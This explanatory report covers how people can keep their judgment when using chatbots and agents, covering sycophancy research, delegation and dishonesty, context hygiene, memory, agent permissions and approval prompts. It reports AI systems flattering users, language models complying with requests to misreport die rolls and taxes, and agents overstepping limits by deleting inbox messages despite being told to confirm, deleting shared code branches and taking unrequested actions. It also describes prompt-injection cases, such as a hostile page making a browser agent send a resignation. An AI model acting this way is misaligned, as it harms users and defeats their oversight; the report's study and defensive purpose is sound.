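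Knowing that chatbots flatter doesn't seem to be enough protection. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real conflict with a chatbot that took their side. Some saw a banner throughout the conversation warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. The warning slightly lowered their trust in the chatbot, but it didn't reliably change how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends.

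### Ratings as a training signal

Chatbots usually let users rate an answer with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Developers can use these ratings in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where they train a *preference model* to predict which answers people will like. A user's rating may therefore affect the answers other people get later.

Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion got a higher share of thumbs up than average. Approval was well below average, though, when a conversation contained signs that the user had acted against her values or made a judgment that wasn't truly hers. It stayed above average when there were signs that she had adopted a false belief, presumably because she didn't know the belief was false. Many ratings are therefore given before the user sees the consequences, or by someone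 the model has already misled.

In Cheng and colleagues' experiments on personal conflicts, participants also rated approving replies 9 to 15% higher in quality and were about 13% more inclined to consult the same source again. But those figures compare approving replies with disapproving ones. When Conlon and Schwardmann made an already agreeable chatbot more agreeable, people found it less useful and less enjoyable. Users may like about as much flattery as they now get. If so, ratings would keep models at that level rather than make them steadily more flattering.

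A test of an actual preference model fits this milder reading. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts likely to elicit answers that take over a user's judgment, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one up to 32 times, and used a standard preference model to pick the best answer. The chosen answers took over the user's judgment about as often as answers picked at random, so the preference model neither strongly favoured such answers nor filtered them out.

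Developers can correct for some of this, for instance by asking people about an answer weeks later, but they still depend on what users report. The daughter can help by waiting to give a thumbs up until she knows how the advice turned out, and by marking down an answer that merely pleased her. One person's ratings have little effect among millions, and the benefit goes mostly to strangers. None of these studies tested whether more careful rating would change a model.

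### How a judgment slips away with the task

A user can also hand over a judgment without asking for one, by telling a model what result she wants and leaving the method open. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) studied this with a die-roll game. Participants watched ten rolls in private and reported the results. They were paid one cent for a reported 1, two for a 2, and so on up to six, so they could earn more by lying without anyone knowing.

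In the first study, the researchers randomly assigned 597 people either to report the die rolls personally or to instruct a machine in one of three ways. Some wrote an explicit rule for each number on the die. Others chose one of three sets of example reports to train the machine on: one honest, one that sometimes inflated the roll and one that always gave a 6. The rest set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

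| How people reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | About 95% |
| Gave the machine explicit rules | About 75% |
| Chose examples to train the machine | About 50% |
| Set a goal on the dial | About 15% |

In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate, and the figures for those who did were much the same. Köbis and colleagues suggest that a vague instruction lets people profit from a lie without explicitly asking for it. Some participants may also have taken the dial as permission, since the experimenters had put "profit" on it. Changing the labels at its ends didn't alter the result, but the new labels still mentioned profit.

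In later studies, people wrote instructions in ordinary language. About a quarter asked for some cheating in the die game, and they asked human helpers about as often as machines. But human helpers carried out only about 25 to 40% of the fully dishonest requests, even though refusing cost them money. Across four language models, the compliance rate was about 95% in the die game and 60% in a game about declaring income for tax. Those models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and current ones may refuse more often. A flat ban on misreporting, placed at the end of the user's own instructions, reduced cheating more than general reminders about honesty did.

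The researchers added that ban, but any user could write one. Someone who tells an agent doing her taxes to "get me the biggest refund you can" has given it an instruction very like the profit dial. If she adds that it must declare all her income, she makes the moral decision herself and delegates only the paperwork. A human assistant might have objected to the first instruction, but she can't count on the agent to do so.

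### A procedure for keeping a judgment

Suppose the daughter has also quarrelled with her brother over who should look after their mother, and wants help with a message to him. The evidence suggests a procedure like this one:

1. Before opening the model, name the decisions to keep. Here they might be whether to apologise and how much to ask of him.
2. Write down a view and the reasons for it in a few sentences, and leave them out of the chat.
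3. Ask for considerations on both sides, especially any that the brother might raise, and ask the model not to give a verdict.
4. Decide, and only then ask for a draft, with firm limits such as "don't bring up the money he borrowed".
5. Read the draft as if he had received it, change whatever doesn't sound right, and rate the model's help once he has replied.

Doing all this makes most sense for the personal matters in which Sharma and colleagues found the highest rates, and for any choice that would be hard to undo. It would be excessive for a recipe or a spreadsheet formula.

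Some of these steps have better evidence than others. None of these studies tested the whole procedure, or whether naming decisions in advance helps people keep making them themselves. In later studies by Köbis and colleagues, after participants had both done the tasks and handed them over, 74% said they would rather do them themselves in future, which suggests that many people would welcome a reason to keep some tasks for themselves.

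Only indirect evidence supports writing down a view before consulting a model. All of Conlon and Schwardmann's participants stated a leaning, including those who got no advice, so their experiment didn't test whether stating it made a difference. Researchers have tested a related habit, deciding before seeing advice, as a remedy for automation bias. The evidence for keeping the view out of the chat is better. In the chatbot's first replies to standard opening messages, a consideration was 23 percentage points more likely to appear if it favoured the leaning in the message. A model that stores earlier conversations may still be able to infer a leaning that the user leaves out.

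Two findings make it reasonable to guess that asking for considerations helps: approving replies tended to leave out the other person, and informative advice influenced people even when it flattered them. Asking for a verdict with reasons is probably not a substitute, because reasons seem to have little effect on whether people follow moral advice.

Explicit limits have the strongest support, because Köbis and colleagues randomly varied the form of instruction and found large differences in honesty. However, they tested this in games played for cents, not in personal messages such as one to a brother.

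### Models that hand the question back

Developers could build part of this procedure into the model. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest a chatbot that interviews the user about her situation before it validates anything. Stanford reports that having a model begin its answer with "wait a minute" makes it more critical. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025) objects to moral assistants that decide for people, because their users' moral abilities might waste away. It also objects to assistants that only help users follow the principles they already have, since those principles may be bad. It favours assistants that show their users sound moral reasoning.

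A model like that could ask the daughter what she wants from her brother, describe how the quarrel might look to him, and point out that her letter to the doctor would reveal the falls. It might do this better than she would by following a list herself, particularly when she is tired or angry. But it should not always hand the question back. Sharma and colleagues say that when a user is in acute danger, immediate safety comes before independence.

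The daughter can still insist on a verdict, or ask a model that is more willing to give one. In the conversations that Sharma and colleagues flagged for value judgments, nearly all users were actively seeking one. Training may also teach a model to sound restrained without being restrained. In Sharma and colleagues' test of the preference model, the program that graded answers sometimes graded identical advice differently only because one answer added a phrase such as "but you know best".

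A model also can't make the daughter call her brother. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 592 people discussed a personal situation with either a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot, then thought about raising it with a friend, partner or relative. Those who used the sycophantic chatbot expected talking to that person to take slightly more effort, and felt more strongly that they had already discussed the situation enough. A chatbot that asks good questions might not have this effect, or it might leave the daughter feeling so well understood that she never calls her brother.

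## Choosing what the model sees

*Context hygiene* means keeping false, outdated, leading, untrusted or needless material out of the model's context. In an ordinary conversation, this means that the user includes the facts that could change the answer, leaves out anything private or irrelevant, and doesn't reveal which answer she hopes for. It also means starting a new conversation when the subject changes or the current one contains a mistake, and checking what the product has stored from earlier conversations.

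### Why old messages keep their influence

Most chat systems have no memory of a conversation apart from its transcript. *Mutable Transcripts* (Barry and Hines, 2026) explains that the software sends the whole transcript to the model each time the user writes, and the model bases its reply on all of it. Suppose the pharmacist types a weight of 64 kg, gets a dose, and then writes "sorry, she's 58 kg now". The next input contains the old weight and the dose based on it as well as the correction, and the model may not take the correction sufficiently into account.

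Researchers call old material that distorts later answers *context pollution*. Much of it comes from the model itself. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, used GPT-5.2 to generate 729 replies from the histories of 150 real conversations. A second model flagged pollution in 14.3% of the replies, spread over 39% of the conversations. Most often, GPT-5.2 had kept using an earlier approach after the user asked for something different. In other cases it reused faulty code or repeated a false fact from an earlier answer.

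Huang and colleagues then replaced the model's earlier answers with unrelated text of the same length and generated the replies again. All 96 faults in the three most common categories disappeared. A second attempt alone might have removed some of them, but probably not all, so the content of the old answers seems to have contributed more to the faults than the length of the conversation.

### Asking without giving the answer away

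A pharmacist who writes "5 mg is right for her, isn't it?" tells the model which answer she wants. Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such wording in *Ask Don't Tell*, a study at the UK AI Security Institute. They took 40 debatable questions, such as whether couples who share a mother tongue have stronger bonds, and rewrote each one as a plain statement, a belief and a conviction. AI graders then scored three models' replies for flattery and undue agreement. Replies to the questions showed almost none, while scores for the other versions were 24 percentage points higher and rose with the user's apparent certainty.

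The graders were language models, and these questions had no right answers. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2026) instead put about 42,000 factual questions to 14 open-weight models, with the user's opinion worded in 21 ways. The most harmful wording was "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" When X was wrong, accuracy fell to 0.28, 0.29 lower than with no opinion at all. Attributing the wrong answer to an unnamed expert lowered accuracy by 0.16. Wrong opinions swayed every model to some extent, but larger models less.

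Newer models resist some leading questions. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked 106 models about 20 personal decisions, such as what to name a cat. Claude Fable 5.1 answered yes to "Is Luna the better choice?" 48% of the time, but to "Luna is the better choice, right?" only about 18% of the time. GPT-6 Astra also agreed less when the question ended in "right?". But when the user wrote "I've settled on Luna" before asking the neutral question, agreement rose by 24 points on average, with increases in 105 of the 106 models. Both "right?" and "I've settled on Luna" reveal the user's preference, so the resistance appears to depend on the phrasing.

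Parikh also found that "maybe?" drew more agreement than "right?" in nearly every model, while Dubois and colleagues found that models agreed more with users who sounded certain. The results may be compatible, because it is easy to agree that Luna is *maybe* the better name, and neither name is wrong. But a user can't count on a tentative tone to get an independent answer, so leaving the preference out is safer.

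Even a neutral question can favor one answer. Across the models Parikh tested, "Should I go with Luna?" got a yes 71% of the time, and "Is Luna the better choice?" got one 48% of the time. When the question also named the alternative, Willow, the figure was 31%. Parikh allowed only yes-or-no replies, so these figures may not apply to normal use, where the user can ask how the two options compare.

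A user who has already written "I'm convinced that..." can ask the model to restate the message as a question before answering it. In Dubois and colleagues' experiments, this reduced sycophancy more than telling the model not to be sycophantic did.

### Giving the facts early and together

Leaving out a hoped-for answer doesn't mean leaving out what the user knows. In Seo and colleagues' experiment, a correct opinion raised the accuracy of every model. The pharmacist can give her facts and keep the dose she expects to herself:

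> An 83-year-old woman with atrial fibrillation weighed 58 kg on the ward this morning. Her creatinine is 1.1 mg/dL, and she takes ketoconazole. What does the label recommend for apixaban, and what else would you need to know?

The date of the weight helps her as much as it helps the model, because she has to look it up. The last question gives the model a chance to ask about anything she has forgotten.

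Models usually follow the material they are given, even when it contradicts what they learned in training. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), Claude followed such material 94% of the time and GPT-5.5 98%. This is helpful if the user supplies a weight measured this morning, but dangerous if the measurement is from last year. The rates fell to 85% and 84% when the model had already committed to an answer earlier in the conversation. The model is therefore most likely to use a fact if the user supplies it before the first answer.

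Giving the model all the facts in one message also helps. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) cites earlier research in which 15 models did 39% worse on average when a question was split across several messages. The models guessed at the missing details and then built on their guesses. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found that the problem persists in systems that look up documents before answering, though at least one model kept nearly all of its accuracy. For some of these systems, merging the conversation into a single prompt eliminated the loss. A user who has added details over several messages can do the same by hand, collecting them in one message and sending it in a new chat.

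### Leaving out what the model does not need

The patient's name, address and hospital number don't affect her dose. If the pharmacist sends them to a hosted model, the pharmacist has to trust other people to protect them. Removing the name may not be enough, because a rare disease and a small town can together identify a patient.

Sometimes a user needs to share a private fact for one task but keep it out of the next. The daughter from the earlier example needs to mention her mother's falls when she asks about bleeding, but her mother doesn't want them in the letter to the doctor. She could ask for the letter in the same conversation and tell the model to leave out the falls, but it is safer to draft it in a separate conversation that never mentions them, with stored memory switched off.

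Text that is merely irrelevant matters less, and the evidence on it is mixed. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) found in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* that unrelated conversations on factual and writing tasks made Llama 4 Scout more agreeable by 15 percentage points and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 9. In other experiments, neutral messages had no harmful effect. A long document from an unknown source is more worrying because it may contain hostile instructions.

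### Starting again after a mistake

Most people who notice a mistake in a chat send a correction. Of the 17 people in Barry and Hines' study, most of them technology professionals, 16 said they did this and only four said they started a new chat. (They could give more than one answer.)

*Reset Is Not Recovery* (Shnaidman, 2026) tested how well corrections work. Seven open-weight models each answered 500 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, and 500 from MMLU-Pro, which has harder questions from many subjects. That gave 14 combinations of model and benchmark. For each question, a scripted user argued for the same wrong answer in three messages, moving from "I think" to "definitely", then asked the model to ignore all this and answer from factual knowledge.

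Shnaidman measured how much influence the false claim still had:

*residual bias = probability of the wrong answer after the reset − probability of the same wrong answer in a clean conversation*

On MMLU-Pro, for example, Mistral-7B gave the chosen wrong answer a probability of 0.091 in a clean conversation. The probability rose to 0.915 after the three messages and fell to 0.750 after the request to ignore them, so the request reversed only about a fifth of the increase. The residual bias is 0.750 − 0.091 = 0.659, where zero would mean that the claim had no remaining effect.

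Shnaidman then compared several remedies. A combination counted as restored only if the residual bias was at most 0.025 and four other figures, including accuracy, had returned close to their clean levels.

| Remedy | What happens to the earlier messages | Combinations restored, out of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| The user asks the model to ignore them | All stay | 2 |
| The user admits that the claim was wrong | All stay | 2 |
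| A system instruction warns against unsupported claims | All stay | 2 |
| The model is told to verify its answer first | All stay | 3 |
| A neutral summary replaces the conversation | The false claim goes | 11 |
| A restatement of the question and known facts replaces the conversation | The false claim goes | 12 |
| The question is asked in a new conversation | All go | 14 |
| The software cuts the earlier messages | All go | 14 |

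The perfect score for a new conversation was almost guaranteed, since the model received the same prompt as in the clean condition. The failure of the spoken corrections is more informative. Partial deletion did little better. In the five combinations in which Shnaidman tested it, deleting the most insistent message reduced the average bias only from 0.462 to 0.408. The average came close to zero only when all three messages were deleted.

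Adding trusted evidence was the only remedy that worked well with the false claims still in place. When Shnaidman added a passage of it, average accuracy rose from 0.368 to 0.929. The passage came from the benchmark's own reference answers, so this result is an upper limit for evidence. A pharmacist who pastes in the dosing paragraph from the right label comes fairly close to those conditions.

These were small models from older generations, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Several showed almost no residual bias on TruthfulQA, though all seven had a bias of at least 0.18 on MMLU-Pro. The transcripts also contained the models' own wrong replies, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the user's insistence from any tendency to stay consistent with those replies.

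Tests on newer models, which used other designs, suggest that the problem is smaller but persists. *MIRAGE* (2026) varied the state of the conversation for assistants that draw on a user's past, and found GPT-5 nearly stable while open models such as Qwen3-VL did much worse. In *Agentic Context Management*, GPT-5.4-mini wrote database queries from requirements that arrived bit by bit. It got 56% right when given the whole conversation and 69% when software removed the model's earlier answers. The figure of 2 in 14 shouldn't be applied to current products, but starting a new conversation takes so little effort that it remains the better choice after a serious mistake.

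It is also better than continuing and hoping that things improve. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) followed six older models through eight rounds of changes to a program. In 40% to 73% of the tasks, some behaviour that had worked stopped working, and later rounds rarely restored it.

### Stored memory

Many products store details from earlier chats and add them to the context of later ones, so a new conversation can include a withdrawn claim or an old opinion that the user didn't type into it.

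Jain and colleagues studied how such material affects a model's advice. For two weeks, 38 American students used a chatbot for their everyday questions, sending an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then gave five models ten accounts of personal conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts where other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Each model responded with no history, with a student's full history, or with a short profile that a model had written from that history. The researchers counted a reply as sycophantic if it didn't even hint that the person had done anything wrong.

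| Model | Sycophantic replies with no history | Change with full history | Change with stored profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

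The profile had the largest effect in three of the five models, although it was much shorter than the history. It came with an instruction to personalise the reply, and Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction may matter more than the details about the user. Commercial products word their instructions differently, so their effects may be weaker or stronger. GPT 5.1, the newest of the five, did not become more agreeable when given a profile.

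In a second test, two of the models explained political topics, and the students rated how closely each explanation matched their own views. The explanations matched more closely only when the model had correctly inferred those views from the student's history. A user may not notice this slant, because an explanation that fits her opinions will probably seem balanced to her.

Where a product shows its stored memory, the user can check it for entries that are wrong, out of date or private. An entry such as "her mother takes 5 mg of apixaban" could make the model's answers wrong months after the dose has changed. Switching memory off altogether seems sensible when the user is asking about a quarrel or a moral question. MIT News' *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* reports that the researchers suggest developers let users moderate personalisation in long conversations. None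 of this research tested whether people who edit their memory get better advice.

### Cutting too much

A user who follows this advice may give the model too little information. If a pharmacist asks only "apixaban dose, 83-year-old woman?", her question contains nothing embarrassing or leading, but it also omits the patient's weight and ketoconazole use.

Huang and colleagues tested how shortening or removing the conversation history affects four models' replies, using real conversations and GPT-5 as the judge. Replacing each of the model's past answers with a one-sentence summary often worked as well as keeping the full text, and sometimes better. Keeping only the latest exchange was often enough too. But deleting the whole history made the replies substantially worse. About 36% of the later messages made sense alone, while the rest referred to something earlier, such as a draft the user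 wanted to change.

Deleting a model's own messages can make it fail every task when it uses tools. *Agentic Context Management* tested three newer models, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.6, as customer-service agents solving telephone faults. With the full conversation, they completed between 68% and 79% of the tasks. When software deleted the agents' own messages, they completed none, because those messages held the only record of the checks they had run. The agents repeated the same checks until they ran out of steps.

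Starting a new session also discards useful corrections. *The Domestic Unprotected Zone* (2026), a study of how chatbots reproduce the discourse of perpetrators, reports that a correction within the same session repaired every eligible reply, including 54 from Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the researchers gave Claude the same 54 prompts in new sessions, the problem returned in 52 replies that day and in all 54 a week later.

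The remedy is to open the new conversation with a short note of what still holds: the goal, the confirmed facts, the decisions already made and any correction that matters. If the model writes this note in the old conversation, it may carry the mistake over. *Agentic Context Management* tested a model that had to condense the history faithfully. Its summaries didn't improve the results, and in 340 of them it never flagged an error by the assistant. In a separate test, a model had to extract the user's requirements. On a small set of maths problems, the final accuracy was 80% when this model read only the user's messages and 40% when it also read the assistant's replies. It is better to write the note from the original records, or at least to check it against them.

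### What software can take over

Developers can automate much of this work. Huang and colleagues describe how the programming tools Claude Code, Codex and Cursor already discard old tool results or summarise early messages as a conversation grows. They also trained a small program to decide, message by message, whether the model needs to see its earlier answers. With this program, the model kept over 99% of its full-history performance while using 87% of the text. Developers can also address leading questions automatically by adding a standing instruction to rephrase statements as questions.

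*Agentic Context Management* proposes a system called AC3. One step reads only the user's messages and lists what she wants. Another compares the assistant's work with the list, and if it finds a problem, the software rebuilds the conversation around the list. On the database queries, this raised GPT-5.4-mini's score from 56% to 76%, more than deleting its answers did. On the telephone faults, however, AC3 scored no better than leaving the conversation alone. It also discards nearly everything the assistant wrote, useful or not.

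In Barry and Hines's prototype, the user decides what to change in a conversation and the software makes the change. At the time of their study, Gemini let people edit only their latest message, while ChatGPT and Claude let them edit an earlier one and continue in a separate branch. With the prototype, a user who has asked about the economy of Ireland can write "Sorry, I meant Iceland", and the software rewrites the whole conversation as if she had asked about Iceland from the start. The 17 participants found the result clearer and easier to use than ordinary chat, though some complained that useful information had disappeared. The study measured their impressions and the length of the transcripts, but not whether later answers were more accurate.

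Context hygiene as a whole is therefore not a safeguard that only the user can apply. Software can shorten a history, rephrase a question and carry a stated correction through a conversation, probably more consistently than a busy person would. It has more trouble with errors that can't be detected from the text. AC3, for instance, treats the user's messages as correct. If the pharmacist types 64 kg by mistake, AC3 will keep that weight and might even discard a reply in which the model questioned it. If the daughter has changed her mind about her brother since last week and hasn't said so, nothing in the text would lead the software to drop what she wrote then. The words "she has fallen twice" also don't show that her mother asked the family to keep the falls quiet.

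## Setting what an agent may reach and approve

An agent gathers much of its own context. If the daughter connects her email account to an assistant, she no longer picks the messages it reads, and she may also have let it reply in her name. She has to decide beforehand which accounts, files and tools to connect, which actions need her approval and how narrowly to state the task. She can still interrupt the agent while it is running.

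In Claude's apps, a user can switch each tool on or off and set each action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block". Anthropic gives the example of someone who always lets Claude read a calendar but wants to approve each invitation before it goes out.

Programmers took up agents early, and they make a similar distinction between letting an agent read things and letting it change them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 98% were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds, and 56% would never give an agent administrator rights. But most would not let an agent even read private material: 62% would never give it access to sensitive data, and 59% ruled out email and other personal information, which the daughter can't do if she wants help with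 her email.

### Three permissions that are dangerous together

An inbox contains messages from strangers, and any of them could hold a prompt injection. The damage depends on the agent's other permissions. If the agent can also see private data and send things out, a hostile message could make it send that data to the attacker. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, calls this combination of untrusted content, private data and a way to send data out the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft, but not all other harms.

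Suppose the daughter wants help each morning with messages about her mother's appointments. Her account also holds hospital letters and the family's messages about the falls.

| What she withholds | What the assistant can still do | What a hostile message could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Read all her mail and reply by itself | Make it send the hospital letters to a stranger |
| Sending | Summarise messages and leave drafts for her | Distort a summary or a draft |
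| Private mail, by using a separate address for appointments | Read and answer messages at that address | Make it cancel an appointment in her name |
| Mail from unknown senders | Read and answer the clinic and her brother | Reach it only through an account she trusts, for instance if her brother forwards the message |

For this task, she loses least by withholding permission to send email, since she can read a draft and send it herself in seconds. Withholding it also protects her from mistakes that involve no attacker, such as a reply to a cousin that mentions the falls. But she also has to block any other way the assistant could send information out, such as sharing a file or posting to a website.

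Developers can build such a cut into a product and leave the user to switch it on. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* describes a setting that turns off live web access, agent mode and live connections to other services. It reached personal accounts in June 2026. Hostile text in an uploaded file can still make an answer wrong, but there are fewer ways for it to get data out. The setting also removes much of what people want an agent for, so the user has to judge when a task is sensitive enough to justify it.

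### What developers say about their defences

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) describes how the company trained an AI attacker to find weaknesses in its web browser's agent. In one demonstration, a user asked for an out-of-office reply and the agent instead sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI retrained the agent against the attacks it found, but wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) reports that the most effective attacks increasingly resemble the tricks con artists play on people. Such messages are harder to filter because they can look like ordinary requests.

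In April 2026, Anthropic wrote that its own measures were no guarantee and asked customers to think carefully about which tools, data and permissions they give an agent. OpenAI later said that even Lockdown Mode "does not guarantee" that data cannot leave, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft*.

The defences have improved, though. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of programming agents with automated checks switched on, run by Trajectory Labs, a firm Anthropic hired. The firm ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each. None succeeded against three Claude models, while 5.8% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The testers had tuned the attacks on an older Claude model, so attacks tuned on the models being tested might do better. Even so, users of current agents are probably much less likely to lose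 data to any single hostile email than users were in 2025.

Some security specialists doubted from the start that better detection would be enough. Charlie Eriksen of Aikido Security told Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, that agents needed much clearer limits on what they may do and whose instructions they should follow. He also thought it reasonable to doubt that the trade-off made sense for everyday users. The low rate of successful attacks in tests weakens his case somewhat, but a single success could still expose years of private mail.

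### Stating the task narrowly

OpenAI advises against instructions such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed", because a hostile message has more influence over an agent with wide latitude. The daughter could instead write, "Draft replies to today's messages from the clinic. Don't delete or forward anything." OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* also recommends giving an agent only the data the task requires. For example, someone researching a holiday can let the agent browse without being signed in to any account.

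Broad instructions cause trouble even without an attacker. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples from the company's internal log of incidents with Claude Code, its programming agent. One user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (old working versions of some code), and it began deleting versions on the shared server, though the user may have meant only those on their own machine. Another said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the closest name, which could have belonged to a colleague.

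But a model may not follow a written instruction. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway, and didn't stop when she told it to. If an action would have serious consequences, it is safer to block it in the product's settings or leave the tool unconnected.

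### How people answer approval prompts

Many agents ask the user to approve a consequential step before taking it. Anthropic's engineers found that Claude Code users accepted 93% of these requests, and by August 2026 the figure was 97%.

Neither figure shows that people left the prompts unread. Most of the requests were probably for safe, routine commands, so a careful reader would have approved nearly all of them too. A study would have to include bad requests to measure whether people notice them.

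Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks without knowing what the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. An automated check, in which a separate model reviews each action, blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers had none of their own work at stake, which may have made them careless, and Anthropic was gathering evidence for a change to its product. Those objections apply less to the drop in refusals over a session, from about 17% of the dangerous commands early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, although the setting hadn't changed.

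In Salerno and colleagues' survey of programmers, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that reading everything would defeat the purpose of using an agent, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

Careful reading doesn't always help, because the request may leave out what matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging people's files. User review played a part in 105 of them. In 80, the user had approved everything in advance, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) argues more generally that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside the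 action. If the assistant asks the daughter to approve "share folder: Mum", the prompt doesn't show that she saved the messages about the falls in that folder last month.

### Approving a plan

An agent can also present its whole plan before it starts. In Claude Code's Plan Mode, the user reads the plan, edits it and approves it once, and can still intervene while the agent works. The daughter might see: "1. Find this week's messages from the clinic. 2. Check the dates against your calendar. 3. Accept the first free appointment." The third step would probably make her realize that she wants to choose the appointment herself. She could easily miss that step if the agent asked her to approve each one separately, among dozens of others.

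Users of Claude Code reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of single requests. This suggests they think harder about plans, although a plan also gives them more to disagree with. Many rejections may be about taste or method, so the 39% figure doesn't show how often people catch a dangerous plan.

A plan is also only a forecast, because the agent may find something unexpected or read a hostile message after the user has approved the plan. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for its later actions. One remedy is to have the agent stop partway through for the user's confirmation. Salerno and colleagues mention an experiment in which 48 participants preferred confirming at intermediate points to confirming only at the end. For the daughter, a good place to stop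 would be after the assistant has found the free dates and before it accepts one.

### When to interrupt

As people get used to an agent, many stop approving its steps and watch it instead. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), newer users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Yet the experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it stops.

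Anthropic interprets this as users switching from approving each action to intervening when something goes wrong. But The Decoder, a technology news site, wrote that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Both descriptions fit the data, since the interruption rate nearly doubled but more than 90% of turns still ran without interruption. The experienced users may also have been attempting harder tasks, which need more correction.

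In 32% of interruptions, people wanted to correct Claude or give it missing technical information, and in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Others had got enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. Few of these reasons suggest that a user had spotted a dangerous action in time. The data come from one product, used mostly for programming, between late 2025 and early 2026, and Claude classified the reasons.

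Interrupting works best when the agent's actions are slow and easy to reverse. A programmer who sees an agent editing the wrong file can stop it and restore the old version. By the time the daughter sees her assistant sending the wrong email, it is too late, so she should stop it earlier, when it opens something unrelated to the task or asks for access the task doesn't need.

### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

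Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Someone using an agent has to pursue her own goal, approve the agent's steps, judge whether they are correct and foresee their consequences, while the agent produces material faster than she can read it. Approval becomes a habit, and because she does less of the work herself, she gradually loses the skill and the grasp of the situation she needs to notice an error. In 1983 the engineering psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an "irony of automation", meaning that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is for the rare occasions when she has to intervene.

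They add that the damage could spread through training. If a developer treats a tired user's approvals as evidence of good work, its models may learn to produce confident, simple plans that are easy to approve without checking.

This position paper includes no new experiment. The falling refusal rate in Anthropic's study supports the claim about fatigue within a session. The evidence for a lasting loss of skill comes partly from users' own reports and from other tasks, such as writing essays, and the effect on training is still a hypothesis. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while it works.

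A better reply is that users can set limits beforehand, which takes less attention than constant watching. An assistant without permission to send email can't send any, however tired the daughter is. Mitchell and colleagues would probably accept much of this, since their remedies include fixed limits on what an agent may do without approval. They also suggest letting an agent finish a logical unit of work before showing the user all the changes together. Their argument is therefore much stronger against approving every step than against human control in general.

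### Limits that decide something

A sandbox is the clearest example of a limit set beforehand. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* recommends it as a way to avoid constantly clicking to approve actions. In Claude Code, the sandbox settings specify which folders and network addresses the agent can reach. Safe commands within those limits run without approval, and the user gets an alert if the agent tries to exceed them. InfoQ (2026) reports that a sandbox with network access off by default reduced permission prompts by 84%.

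Rules that users write themselves have done less well. Yan had 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day. The assistant took 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for what the participants had asked, and seven went beyond it, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Some participants reviewed each action and approved or refused it. Others reviewed only the actions that a model referred to them, which included all seven unrequested ones. The rest began by setting a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and private information.

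| How permission worked | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The user decided every action | 18 | 60% |
| A model approved some actions and referred the rest | 10 | 54% |
| The user set rules beforehand | 11 | 40% |

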